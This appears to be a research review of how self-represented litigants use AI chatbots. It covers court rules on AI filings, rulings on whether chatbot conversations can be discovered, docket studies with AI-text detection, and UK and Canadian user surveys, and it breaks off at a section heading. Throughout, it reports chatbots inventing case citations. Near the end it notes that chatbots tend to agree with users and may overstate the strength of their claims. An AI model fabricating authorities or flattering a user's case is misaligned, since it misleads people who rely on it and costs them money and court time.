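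Husch Blackwell's *Navigating the New Frontier* describes three main approaches among courts that have rules on AI. Some require filers to disclose and certify their use of AI, some prohibit it, and some rely on the ordinary duties that come with signing a filing. The law firm calls disclosure and certification the most common approach. One magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, for example, wants filers to name the tool, mark the passages it wrote, and certify that a person has checked every citation.

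The best-known ban on self-represented litigants using AI to draft filings no longer exists. In April 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri stated in *Self-Represented Litigants (SRL)* (2024) that "[n]o portion of any pleading, written motion, or other paper" could be drafted by AI. Bloomberg Law wrote at the time that this was the only one of at least 22 court rules on AI to ban self-represented litigants alone. That reading was reasonable because the ban appeared on a page for people without lawyers, but the next sentence also mentioned attorneys, so the ban's scope was not entirely clear.

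Ropes & Gray dates the notice that replaced it to 24 September 2024. The Missouri court's current page makes self-represented litigants and lawyers equally responsible for what they file, "including any portion generated with artificial intelligence". One judge there, Joshua Divine, also requires everyone who appears before him to certify either that AI will not draft any part of a filing or that someone will check what it drafts.

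Other bans remain, and they also cover lawyers. Judge Christopher Boyko, in northern Ohio, forbids using generative AI to prepare filings but allows Westlaw, Lexis and public search engines such as Google. But search engines now give AI-written answers, so a litigant could believe he was following Boyko's order and still end up with the kind of source that Chastain cited in Missouri.

The Fifth Circuit considered, but decided against, a rule that would have required lawyers and unrepresented filers to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a person had reviewed everything it generated. The Texas Lawbook printed the proposal, and eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) notes that the court never adopted it. The court can still punish false citations under its existing powers, as it did in February 2026.

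Florida has also moved away from requiring disclosure. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) called local courts' separate orders on AI a "patchwork". Since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a filing in the state, with or without a lawyer, represents that the authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Local courts may no longer require people to disclose AI use, but may still warn them about it.

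Texas proposed something similar later that month. The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) would make a signature a promise that the signer has checked the filing, "including that the legal citations, quotations, and holdings are not fabricated". The court expected the change to take effect on 1 October 2026, but Demir still described it as a proposal that month.

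Like federal Rule 11, both texts let signers certify to the best of their knowledge that a filing has good grounds, but signers must certify without that qualification that the authorities it cites are real. Anyone in Florida who signs a filing that cites an invented case therefore makes a false representation to the court, even if they sincerely believe the case is real.

Judges in both states can choose whether to impose sanctions, and the signer gets a chance to respond first. Under the Texas text, judges would also have to presume good faith and keep penalties proportionate. Before striking a filing or dismissing a case, they would have to try a milder measure or explain why one wouldn't be enough. The Texas text addresses litigants who can't pay a fine more directly than most other rules do.

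The Texas and Florida rules may differ on misrepresented authority. The Texas rule covers fabricated holdings but not disputes about how to interpret a real case, and a chatbot's slanted summary could count as either. In the Florida rule, "accurately cited" might cover what a case decided or only its name and numbers.

### Why a true disclosure can accompany a false citation

Canada's Federal Court requires parties to disclose generative AI in their filings, and Ontario requires them to certify that every case in their written argument is authentic. Macintosh Zheng argues that neither amounts to verification. A judge learns from a disclosure that someone used AI, but not whether the cases are real, and a litigant who has never heard of invented citations will certify fake ones in good faith.

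He argues this alongside his count of 111 decisions, but doesn't test it by comparing filings from before and after either requirement. Still, the reasoning is hard to fault, and there is at least one clear example. Ehrlich, in Israel, told the court that he had used AI, and cited many judgments that did not exist.

The rules differ in what happens when a litigant fully believes a false citation.

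| Rule | What the litigant must do | What happens if the litigant trusts a false citation |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Say that AI helped | The litigant complies, and the citation stays in |
| Certificate of authenticity | State that every case is real | The litigant signs a false statement honestly |
| Certificate of human review | State that a person checked the text | The litigant may count reading it through as a check |
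| Ban | Write without AI | The rule works only if the litigant knows about it and obeys |
| Signature rule | Sign the filing | The litigant breaks the rule without knowing it |

None of these rules includes instructions for looking up a case. A certificate could still help by making a person wonder why the court is asking, particularly if the form says that chatbots invent cases. Disclosure could also help judges decide which filings to check first. But the people who disclose would be the honest ones. Soliman, who supports a special affirmation for self-represented litigants, concedes that courts can't easily tell whether anyone else used AI.

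### Guidance for people without lawyers

Official guidance can explain requirements that a rule only states. New Zealand's courts published separate guidelines for judges, lawyers and non-lawyers in December 2023, and the version for non-lawyers warns that chatbots can make up cases. Queensland's courts published guidelines for non-lawyers in 2024. In New South Wales, a Supreme Court practice note in force since February 2025 requires anyone who prepares written submissions to check that the citations exist. They may not rely only on another AI tool for this check, a mistake that a trusting user could easily make.

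England's guidance, first issued in December 2023, is mainly for judges. Later versions have kept its advice on litigants in person, who may have no other source of help and can rarely check what a chatbot tells them. A judge who suspects AI use can ask what checks the litigant has made and explain that the litigant is responsible for what they submit. Asking seems more useful than requiring a certificate, because a judge can tell from the answer whether the litigant checked by reading the case or by asking the chatbot again.

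In *GNX v Children's Guardian* (May 2025), a New South Wales tribunal adjourned the hearing after the applicant admitted that he had relied on ChatGPT for his written argument. The tribunal cautioned him about using it for legal advice and suggested that he see a lawyer. It later found that he had described one of his authorities incorrectly.

Guidance on a court's website can only help people who find it. Someone who drafts an appeal with ChatGPT may never visit the website, and if they already trust the draft, they have little reason to look for warnings about it.

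### Whether the other side can read the chats

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Employers' lawyers have begun to ask for their opponents' chatbot conversations. Schwanda Rountree, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Law, says that what a worker first told a chatbot may differ from the later complaint, and that the difference could damage the worker's case.

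The main protection is the work-product rule, which ordinarily lets a party withhold material prepared for a lawsuit. It is meant to stop one side from taking the other's strategy. In four 2026 rulings, courts considered whether the rule covers chats with AI.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, decided in Michigan on 10 February, the defendants asked for everything about a self-represented woman's use of AI in her employment discrimination case, and the judge refused. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* quotes his view that the chats showed "her thought process" and were not existing evidence. The Employer Handbook's *The Civil Case That Brings Some Sanity to the AI Privilege Debate* adds that the request came after the deadline, so it would have failed anyway. The missed deadline makes the judge's reasoning about AI a little less authoritative.

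A week later, in *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York reached the opposite result. The defendant, accused of securities fraud, had a lawyer but had discussed his defence with Anthropic's chatbot Claude on his own initiative. The judge held that neither the work product doctrine nor attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential talks with a lawyer, covered those conversations.

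In *Morgan v. V2X*, decided in Colorado on 30 March, the judge explained how both rulings could be right. Heppner had acted apart from his lawyer, but a self-represented litigant is both party and advocate, so that gap "does not exist in the pro se context", as quoted in National Law Review. She also reasoned that self-represented litigants, who must meet the same standard as represented ones, "should be afforded the same protections", according to EDRM's *Important A.I. Work Product and Protective Order Decision* (2026).

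Her ruling still required the plaintiff to name the AI tool, and it set conditions for anyone who wanted to put confidential documents from the case into a chatbot (Kirkland & Ellis, 2026).

In June, a New York state judge applied the same reasoning in *Assini v. Hayward*, where the opposing party had subpoenaed OpenAI for a self-represented defendant's ChatGPT prompts. The judge blocked the subpoena but warned that AI use "cannot go unfettered" (Gregg and Clinton, 2026, *AI Discovery After Heppner*).

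All four rulings come from trial-level judges, so other courts are free to disagree. The three that favour self-represented litigants seem fair, because a lawyer's notes to a colleague about a weak argument would stay private, and a chatbot is the nearest thing to a colleague that many of these litigants have. Vyas (2026), in *Confidentiality of AI Conversations*, would explicitly extend protection to the chatbot's replies, which often reveal what the litigant asked.

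Protecting chats from disclosure may also encourage litigants to check their work better, because a litigant who expects an opponent to read the chat might hesitate to type "is this case real?" or "what is wrong with my argument?". However, it also means that the best evidence of how far people trust chatbots will mostly stay out of the court record.

### No good test of deterrence

No study seems to have measured whether sanctions or rules reduce false citations, and the available trends point in different directions. Bloomberg Law's *More AI-Using Litigants Getting Caught Hallucinating* (2025) found that cases where courts caught lawyers or self-represented litigants misusing AI increased sevenfold during 2025. Liu and colleagues treat continued growth as a sign that sanctions haven't solved the problem. Demir makes the same point about new rules, noting that 1,264 of the 2,203 matters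 in Charlotin's database by October 2026 came from that year.

These figures can't show whether penalties worked. AI use was growing at the same time, so there might have been even more false citations without penalties, and the fall in quarterly counts during 2026 could be due to better AI instead.

Individual cases suggest that sanctions don't always stop the person who receives them. After the $66,000 order, the "a.com" plaintiff filed a 456-page appeal brief made up largely of his old motions. Strom reports that the judge had already criticised at least two of those motions for fake citations. But he is an extreme case, and people who stopped after a fine would not appear in the news.

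There are also good reasons to expect little deterrence among self-represented litigants in general. Suppose that judges write up one in ten of their false citations, and fine one in twenty of the people involved. Then one false citation in 200 leads to a fine. If the average fine is $3,000, the expected cost is $15, much less than the value of an afternoon spent in a law library. (The first number is a guess, and few litigants would do this sum, but most have probably never heard of anyone being fined.)

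More importantly, a threat can only deter people who think they might be doing something wrong. A higher fine may deter a litigant from filing a citation they suspect is false, but not one they believe is real, because the threat then seems to be aimed at other people. Litigants who believe their false citations are real need to learn how chatbots fail, and a prompt warning from a judge may teach them this as well as a fine would.

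A real fall in false citations could mean only that litigants trust chatbots less, not that they have become better at judging when to trust them. If penalties frighten people away from chatbots, as Liu and colleagues fear, courts will see fewer invented cases, but some people will lose the only help they had.

Before 15 June 2026, some local courts in Florida required disclosure or certification and others did not. Since then, all of them have had the same signature rule. To test whether the local orders affected false citations, a researcher could draw random samples of self-represented litigants' briefs from both groups of courts, before and after that date, and look up every citation. If false citations changed by the same amount in both groups, the orders probably made little difference.

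To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5% in the share of briefs with a false authority, a simple before-and-after comparison would need about 430 briefs from each period. Comparing the change in two groups of courts would need several times as many. Much of the first step, checking whether each case exists, could be automated.

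## Studies of court dockets: more people filing alone, and how their cases end

Every lawsuit has a docket, the court's running list of everything filed and ordered in the case. Researchers can therefore use dockets to study self-represented litigants, including the majority who never appear in a ruling about false citations. Two American studies from 2026 do this for the federal courts. They show a steep rise in the number of people suing without a lawyer, and little sign that chatbots help them win.

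### Nearly twice as many plaintiffs

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) analysed more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since fiscal 2005, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. For almost two decades, about 11% of the cases had a self-represented party. The share then rose to 16.8% in three years.

| Fiscal year | Self-represented cases | Share (courts' administrative office) | Share (Federal Judicial Center) |
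|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 2005–2022 | 23,210 | about 11% | about 14% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% | 14.9% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% | 17.1% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% | 19.9% |

The two official databases give different levels, but the share rises by almost six percentage points in both.

Nearly all of the growth comes from plaintiffs. Self-represented plaintiffs brought 39,167 cases in 2025, compared with an average of 19,705 a year between 2015 and 2022, while the number of cases in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell slightly. This is the pattern to expect if suing has become easier, because plaintiffs choose to go to court and defendants don't. Cases with lawyers on both sides did not become less common, which suggests that most of the new plaintiffs would not otherwise have sued, even with a lawyer.

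Shah and Levy use a small economic model to predict where self-representation should grow most. Suppose a lawyer costs *p* and is worth *V* to a plaintiff, counting the better result and the effort saved. The plaintiff hires one if *V* is at least *p*. A chatbot makes it easier to write a decent complaint alone, which lowers *V* by *a*. Plaintiffs whose *V* was between *p* and *p* + *a* now do without a lawyer, so the change should be largest in types of case where many plaintiffs had a *V* only slightly above *p*.

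To test this, they sorted 86 case types by how common self-representation was before ChatGPT. The self-represented share rose sharply in the "simple" half, which includes civil rights (51%) and foreclosure (31%), but barely changed in the "complex" half, which includes patents (3%).

This fits the model, but it is weak evidence that chatbots are the cause. If the number of self-represented cases doubled everywhere for any reason, their share would rise from 51% to about 68% in civil rights cases but only from 3% to 6% in patent cases.

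The clearest link between a chatbot and new lawsuits comes from Vermont. Self-represented cases there rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024, nearly all of them from immigrants asking a judge to order the immigration agency to decide an overdue application. Online guides explained how to file. The writer of one Reddit guide had drafted the papers with Microsoft's free Copilot and then, knowing that "just AI wasn't enough", paid a freelance lawyer $150 to review them, a sensible and inexpensive check. Vermont has too few cases to explain the national rise, though. In all but six states, filings in 2025 exceeded the highest annual number before ChatGPT.

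### Finding AI text in complaints

To find out whether AI was writing the complaints, Shah and Levy took 200 random federal complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran all 1,600 through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, then 1.0% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026.

The sample includes complaints by lawyers as well as by self-represented litigants, but accounts of the study often omit this. Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* presents the figures as evidence about self-represented filings. Even a hostile review, Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, describes all 1,600 documents as self-represented filings.

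The mistake matters because the 18% could mean very different things. If self-represented litigants wrote 16.8% of the 200 complaints from 2026, they wrote about 34. Pangram flagged 36. Perhaps almost every self-represented litigant used AI and almost no lawyer did, or perhaps both groups used it equally often. (The true number is probably below 34, because the documents come from a public archive filled mostly by lawyers, journalists and researchers.)

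With one false alarm in 800 older complaints, the true rate on complaints like these is probably below 0.7%, even allowing for chance, so false alarms can't explain 36 flags in 200. But lawyers probably wrote most of the older complaints. Georgetown Law cites research in which AI detectors wrongly flagged non-native English speakers more often than others, and complaints written mostly by lawyers are a poor test of that. Several hundred complaints that self-represented litigants wrote before 2022 would be a better test.

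Pangram probably also misses a lot of AI text. Georgetown Law cites a study in which paraphrasing cut a detector's success rate from 70.3% to 4.6%. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that Pangram and another detector either failed on court filings or needed extensive tuning. Legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and many stock phrases, which makes it harder for a detector to tell AI text from human text.

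The Stanford researchers also found that one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. To address this, they calibrated their own estimates with filings that judges had criticised for fake citations and filings from before ChatGPT. But people who file fake citations may edit less than other AI users, so a detector tuned on their filings could miss those of more careful users.

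For these reasons, a trend measured with one detector at one setting is more reliable than any single percentage. Pangram's figures are good evidence that AI drafting has grown fast but much weaker evidence of how common it is.

### A score for AI-like prose

Cohen-Sasson avoided the problem of mixed authorship by using only complaints from self-represented plaintiffs. He collected 12,842 complaints filed between 2018 and 2025 in civil rights and "other statutory" cases, the two groups where self-representation had grown most.

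He used his own score rather than a commercial detector. It combines three features that earlier research associates with AI prose: sentences of similar length, frequent use of certain words common in chatbot output, and a varied vocabulary. Each complaint gets a rank between 0 and 1 on each feature, and the ranks add up to a score between 0 and 3. A complaint counts as AI-flagged if it scores above 2.25, which means an average rank above 0.75. For example, a complaint with ranks of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 scores 2.3 and is flagged.

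Some complaints written before ChatGPT existed were also above the threshold, so Cohen-Sasson subtracts the share of older complaints above it from the share of newer ones. The difference is 13.9 percentage points for free-form complaints and 4.3 points for those on standard court forms, which leave less room for chatbot-written prose.

The best evidence that the score detects AI is that the three features increasingly occur together. Complaints in the top quarter on all three were 1.3 times as common before ChatGPT as they would be if the features were unrelated, and 2.6 times as common afterwards, as one would expect if a single new source were producing the text. Cohen-Sasson also shows that the flagged share rose with the number of ChatGPT users, but this is weaker evidence because many other things rose during those three years.

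The net figure is an estimate for the whole group and doesn't identify which complaints involved AI. Of the 2,317 finished cases in Cohen-Sasson's main comparison, 406 (17.5%) had AI-flagged complaints. If the share is similar among unfinished cases, about one flagged complaint in five would probably have been flagged anyway.

AI-flagged complaints had a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in unflagged complaints from the same period. The measure includes citations to statutes and regulations as well as cases, and it doesn't show whether the citations are real or relevant.

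Most AI-flagged complaints do not come from habitual litigants. The plaintiff's name was new to the sample in 79.4% of them, compared with 70.2% of other complaints.

The plaintiffs with flagged complaints don't seem to be especially poor either. Courts waive the filing fee for people who can't afford it, and the waiver rates for flagged and unflagged complaints were statistically indistinguishable (27.3% and 24.4%). Among all self-represented plaintiffs, the rate fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release. Cohen-Sasson concludes that the growth did not come mainly from the people whom debates about access to justice usually focus on. But the number of plaintiffs grew so much that, if those rates apply to his quarterly totals, fee-waiver cases still increased by about 31%, while cases by people who paid the fee increased by about 72%.

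### How the cases end

Recent cases are hard to study because many are still open. Shah and Levy therefore look only at the first 180 days of each case and leave out cases filed too recently to have reached that point. Among the self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, the results were much the same before and after ChatGPT.

| Result within 180 days | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
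| A judge dismissed the case | about 60% | 63% |
| The parties settled | about 20% | 23% |
| The self-represented side lost a judgment | 19% | 13% |
| The self-represented side won a judgment | under 1% | under 1% |

Cohen-Sasson's results look worse for AI users. Among finished cases, judges dismissed 61.1% of those with AI-flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others. The flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant answered (47.8% against 39.0%).

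His data can't show whether AI users win more or less often. The win rate was 6.4% for flagged complaints and 8.4% for unflagged ones. These rates are higher than Shah and Levy's because he leaves out dismissals and settlements and counts only cases that ended in a clear judgment for one side. Only 47 cases with flagged complaints ended that way, and three of them were wins. With so few cases, the true win rate for flagged complaints could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 17%.

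The two studies' findings on dismissals can both be correct. Shah and Levy compare all self-represented cases before and after ChatGPT, while Cohen-Sasson compares two groups of complaints filed after it. If 17.5% of complaints have a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher than the rest, they raise the overall rate by 1.3 points. A change that small is easy to miss, and the overall rate in Shah and Levy's data rose by three points.

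Errors in the AI flag probably make the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose that 80% of flagged complaints and 30% of unflagged ones were written with AI, and that the errors are unrelated to the quality of the case. The two groups then differ by only 50 percentage points in AI use, so an observed gap of 7.5 points implies a true gap of 15. But the errors may well be related to quality. A careful user who rewrites the chatbot's draft is less likely to be flagged and more likely to have a sound complaint. In that case, some of the gap reflects careless use of AI rather than AI use in general.

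Pending cases distort the comparison in the opposite direction. For example, if half of all cases were dismissed after six months and half settled after 18 months, regardless of AI use, dismissals would make up 50% of the finished cases filed two years ago but 100% of those filed one year ago, because none of the newer cases would have settled yet. AI-flagged complaints are more recent on average, since AI use has grown. If 60% of flagged complaints and 40% of unflagged ones were a year old and the rest were two years old, the dismissal rates among finished cases would be 71% and 63%, a gap of almost nine points that AI did not cause.

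Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that pending cases could affect his results. He could check this by giving every complaint the same follow-up period, as Shah and Levy do. Until someone does this, the extra dismissals are only suggestive. But a case that goes to trial nearly always takes more than 180 days, so Shah and Levy's method provides little evidence about the strongest cases.

Cohen-Sasson offers several explanations for the gap, if it is real. Federal judges dismiss complaints that lack plausible facts, and a chatbot is better at producing legal prose than at working out which facts a claim needs. Chatbots may also encourage people to file weaker cases. Drafting a complaint used to take enough work to discourage some people, and a lawyer might have warned others that they would lose. A chatbot removes most of the work and tends to agree with its user.

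That last explanation involves trust that citation checks can't measure. A plaintiff may verify every case in the complaint and still believe a chatbot's overly favourable view of the claim, then spend $405 on the filing fee and months on a case with little chance of success. However, most self-represented plaintiffs lost before chatbots existed, so a high failure rate alone doesn't show that chatbots misled anyone.

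### Whether chatbots caused the rise

Jason Tashea, who directs technology and data work at the National Center for State Courts, told Law360 that nobody has shown that AI is causing lawsuits that would not otherwise have happened. He said AI text in complaints is no surprise because everyone now uses AI to write everything. Shah and Levy partly agree. They say the trend is hard to explain without AI, but they don't claim to have shown that AI caused it. The critics suggest several other explanations, which the data can partly test.

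Debt may explain some of the increase in people filing alone, but it doesn't appear to be the main cause. Georgetown Law points out that American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025 and that people who fall behind get sued and can't afford a lawyer. But people who get sued are defendants, and cases with a self-represented defendant did not increase much. Hardship might also lead people to sue without a lawyer, for example over a foreclosure. If hardship were the main cause, though, a growing share of plaintiffs would probably need a fee waiver, and that share fell.

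The Great Recession, which began in late 2007, is the critics' best precedent for a rise caused by economic trouble. Tashea notes that self-represented filings rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013. Georgetown Law, using Shah and Levy's own data, gives an increase of 42% between 2008 and 2012. Both increases are much smaller than the recent one, which put the 2025 total 79% above the earlier average. Economic trouble could explain some of the recent rise, but probably not most of it.

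Another possible cause is weaker federal enforcement. According to Georgetown Law, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or weakened 42 enforcement actions by October 2025, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new litigation. People these agencies might have protected could be suing for themselves. This fits the types of case that grew, but much of the growth came before the change of government in January 2025. By September 2024, annual filings were already about 8,300 above the old average, which is 45% of the total increase. Weaker enforcement may have contributed to the rest, which includes the largest single-year jump.

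Georgetown Law also notes that the increase began in 2021, before ChatGPT, but this early increase was mostly a recovery from the pandemic. In the Federal Judicial Center's figures, the self-represented share fell from 14.1% in 2019 to 12.5% in 2021, then returned to 14.1% in 2022. It had never before come close to the 19.9% it later reached. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT and by 3.0 points a year afterwards.

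Immigration detention may also account for some of the rise. The chief magistrate judge of Colorado's federal court expects civil filings there to double to 7,000 in 2026. Focal News' *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026) attributes this to petitions from immigration detainees as well as to AI-assisted suits. Shah and Levy count detainees' petitions among their "simple" cases, so a surge in detention could be mistaken for an effect of chatbots. Detention can't explain the whole rise, because the self-represented share of plaintiffs in civil rights cases alone went from 28.2% to 35.6%, according to Cohen-Sasson. But studies that extend into 2026 will need to separate the effects of detention and chatbots.

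The objection to detectors weakens the main finding least, because the count of cases doesn't depend on a detector. AI probably accounts for a substantial part of the rise, but none of the evidence shows how large that part is.

### State courts

State courts handle most American lawsuits. Saxena (2026), in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, describes state judges who have more than 100 cases on some mornings. Shah and Levy expect chatbots to have a larger effect in state courts than in federal ones because the fees are lower and the rules simpler, but there is much less data on state courts.

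The Stanford study is the first to measure AI text in state trial courts, according to KQED. Unlike Shah and Levy's test, it separates lawyers from self-represented litigants. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that 72% of self-represented litigants' complaints in Santa Clara County showed signs of AI in 2026, up from 19% in 2024. The figure for lawyers' complaints was about a third. Santa Clara is in Silicon Valley, so people there may use AI more than people elsewhere.

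If AI use is anywhere near that high in federal court, many of Cohen-Sasson's unflagged complaints also came from chatbots. Comparing flagged with unflagged complaints will then become less useful every year, because few people will still write without AI.

National counts are less informative. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that civil filings in state courts rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, mainly because of contract disputes. A researcher at the National Center for State Courts said that court administrators don't know whether AI was the reason. Self-represented plaintiffs seem unlikely to have caused the increase. Contract cases include debt collection, where the plaintiff usually has a lawyer, and the federal figures show little change in the self-represented share that early. Companies may have used AI to file debt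 claims in bulk, a possibility that researchers neglect, according to Georgetown Law.

### What people gain by filing

Cohen-Sasson distinguishes access to drafting (being able to produce a complaint that a court will accept) from access to a remedy (being able to get something from the case). Chatbots have clearly expanded access to drafting. The evidence on access to a remedy is mixed, but more favourable than the low win rate suggests.

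More cases mean more successes, even if each case is no more likely to succeed. According to Shah and Levy, settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter before ChatGPT to more than 900 by mid-2025. Dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500, or about two and a half additional dismissals for every additional settlement. Self-represented litigants still won judgments in fewer than 1% of the approximately 4,000 cases that finished each quarter. The dockets don't show the settlement amounts or how many of these litigants used a chatbot.

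Georgetown Law argues that outcomes may even be improving, since self-represented litigants lose fewer judgments and settle more often than before. It leaves out the rise in dismissals, but dismissals and lost judgments together still fell from 79% of results to 76%. This three-point drop could easily come from a change in the kinds of case people bring.

A person can be better off losing a case than never being heard. Cohen-Sasson cites research on procedural justice, which treats taking part in a case and having an official consider one's complaint as valuable in themselves. It is less clear how much a plaintiff benefits if the case ends before the other side has to answer.

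Documented successes are scarce. Nan Zhong contacted about 80 lawyers and legal organisations before suing four universities for racial discrimination after they rejected his son. None took the case, so he and his son drafted the complaints with AI. Law360 reports that he has since partly defeated a motion to dismiss, and that AI helped him push back when the other side threatened to make him pay its legal fees. Zhong, who speaks English as a second language and has no legal training, calls AI "a game changer". But he hasn't yet won a case, and as an engineering manager at Google, he is probably better than most people at getting useful answers from a chatbot.

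A defence lawyer, James Tyminski, described the opposite experience to Law360. A woman suing one of his firm's clients filed five or six very long amended complaints, which he thinks AI helped to write. The court struck most of them and then dismissed her case. Tyminski believed she would have recovered something with a lawyer. He was on the other side, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the strength of her claim, though lawyers in general have a reason to say that people need them.

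Strom notes that no database records successful chatbot users. A litigant who files a false citation may end up in Charlotin's database, but one who settles after sending a well-drafted complaint leaves no record of having used AI. Known failures therefore outnumber known successes, but the size of the gap is very weak evidence of the true ratio.

Riana Pfefferkorn, who was not involved in the Stanford study, told Focal News that if AI helps litigants draft documents but not win, they will need to adjust their expectations of it. The dockets can't show what litigants expect. A plaintiff may file a chatbot-drafted complaint believing it has a one-in-ten chance of success, because not filing would mean no chance, and that estimate may be accurate.

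### Costs to opponents and courts

Opponents pay for much of this. Kristin White, a lawyer who defends employers, told Strom that a case against a self-represented plaintiff costs 10% to 15% more than a typical one, because these plaintiffs demand larger settlements and file more motions. Another defence lawyer said she was getting responses to her filings within an hour. These are estimates, not measurements, from lawyers who are paid for the extra work. The lawyers opposing the "a.com" plaintiff, an extreme case, had asked for more than $210,000, so the $66,000 award left some $144,000 of the claimed cost uncovered.

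The clearest measure of the effect on courts is the number of docket entries, which include motions, responses, orders and hearing dates. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases in 54 federal districts together generated 158% more entries in their first 180 days than the earlier average. There were about 1.9 times as many cases, with an average of about 1.4 times as many entries in each. So far this hasn't caused visible delays, since the share of self-represented cases finished within 180 days has stayed about the same.

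Judges disagree about how much of a problem the filings are. Liu and colleagues quote a Virginia federal court's complaint that AI increases litigants' "ability to draft voluminous pleadings". Patrick Schiltz, the Minnesota chief judge, wrote when dismissing one suit that a litigant "cannot dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court". But Judge Braswell often finds arguments easier to follow when AI has helped draft them, even if they contain errors, according to The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling*. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) reports that many other judges also find such cases easier to rule on. The extra work may therefore be less than a longer docket suggests.

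Levy told 404 Media that chatbots may make it easier for people to go to court but also increase the backlog of cases. Congress sets the number of federal judges, and courts can't refuse cases, so other litigants could eventually wait longer.

Georgetown Law objects to calling self-represented litigants a burden at all, and Shah and Levy's figures give that objection some support. Entries per case also rose in cases with lawyers, from 18.2 to 22.5, and those cases are about five times as numerous. If the per-case figures are applied to the national totals, self-represented cases added very roughly 570,000 entries a year, and cases with lawyers added about 1.1 million. An entry in a self-represented case may take a judge more time, because no lawyer has narrowed the issues first. But if AI is lengthening dockets, lawyers are probably adding at least as much to them as self-represented litigants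 are.

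## Surveys, shared chats and forum posts: how people use and check chatbot advice

Court records leave out most people who ask a chatbot about a legal problem, because many disputes never reach a court and most filings never lead to a ruling about citations. Evidence on these users comes mainly from surveys and online posts, in which people describe their own behaviour, and from one collection of real conversations.

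JUSTICE, a British legal charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, surveyed 3,287 people in the UK in December 2025 and January 2026. According to JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, 1,428 of them had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. The researchers invited the 233 to share their chatbot conversations, and 77 did.

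### What people ask for

People most often asked direct questions about their rights and options, on matters such as faulty goods, tenancy deposits and unfair dismissal. Many also wanted help with writing. Some asked the chatbot to make a complaint they had drafted stronger or friendlier, while others asked for a whole letter. One person contacted by a bailiff about council tax on a former home wanted "a script for me to say on the phone".

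Some people used the chatbot to check on their lawyers, according to Legal Futures' *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support*. One pasted in an email from their own solicitor and asked for it in "normal person language". Another thought it "very unprofessional" that a solicitor handling a property transaction had checked a building's height on Google Maps. Asking for a second opinion doesn't require much trust in whoever gives it. But unlike most self-represented litigants, these users had a professional's answer to compare with the chatbot's.

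Few of these requests would lead anyone to cite an authority to a judge. A person who needs to know what to say to a bailiff may get useful advice from an answer that cites no law. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) quotes nine queries, none of which is about whether an authority is real. That is weak evidence about checking, because people chose which chats to share, and the chats would not show whether someone had looked up a case elsewhere.

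The researchers have not yet assessed the quality of the chatbots' replies or what people did with them. They plan to begin doing so through follow-up interviews.

### How many people use chatbots, and who is left out

Chatbot use seems to be more common among people who are in court. Canada's National Self-Represented Litigants Project runs a permanent survey, and added a question about AI in April 2024. Yong and Cornwall (2026), in *Tracking the Trends of the Self-Represented Litigant Phenomenon*, report that 103 of the 237 people who answered it by August 2025 (43%) had used AI to prepare their case. These people found the survey themselves, so they may be unusually keen on self-help tools. But a higher rate is plausible, because a lawsuit involves more paperwork than an ordinary dispute.

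Some published figures are much higher. Rev, which sells transcription software, reports in its *Survey* that 65% of Americans have used a chatbot for legal purposes. This is hard to believe, since Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) gives a lower figure for chatbot use of any kind. Rev's sample probably overrepresented chatbot users.

In the British study, chatbot users were younger than other people with disputes, and more likely to be male and employed. Disputes were about equally common at all ages, but 26% of 18- to 24-year-olds with a dispute had used a chatbot, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64. JUSTICE warns that chatbots may widen the gap in access to justice for women, older people and the unemployed. The survey may well understate the divide, because the researchers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part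 in research, and people who rarely go online are unlikely to be on it.

Chatbot users were also less likely to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%) and somewhat more likely to have gone to a legal helpline or Citizens Advice, a charity that gives free advice. Some may have used a chatbot instead of paying a solicitor, while others probably couldn't afford one and tried whatever free help they could find.

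The Canadian respondents were mostly women, and 62% of those who gave their income earned less than C$50,000 a year. Yong and Cornwall don't report these figures separately for AI users, so it is unclear whether the British pattern holds in Canada. One respondent with limited English described relying heavily on AI as "a thinking assistant and writing partner". Without a chatbot, someone in that position may file a document that the judge can't follow.

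### How much checking people report

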